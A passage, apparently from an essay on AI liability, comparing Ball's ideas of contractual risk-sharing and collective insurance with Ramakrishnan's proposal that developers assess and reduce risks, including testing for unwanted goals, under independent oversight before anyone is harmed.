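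Ball also imagines AI agents negotiating contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers, in exchange for protection from tort claims. A reader commented on the essay that the hard question is what a careless developer owes a stranger with whom it has no contract. Ball's contracts could provide compensation for third parties, but they would have no part in negotiating the terms.

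Ball argues that liability alone is a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme risks. Ramakrishnan's insolvency example suggests that even managers who calculated carefully might spend too little on prevention. Ball thinks the long-term answer may be a collective insurance scheme like the federally supported one for nuclear power. Ramakrishnan would require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt, and would give independent experts or officials the power to check. A developer would then have to test for unwanted goals whether or not it could pay for the harm they might cause.
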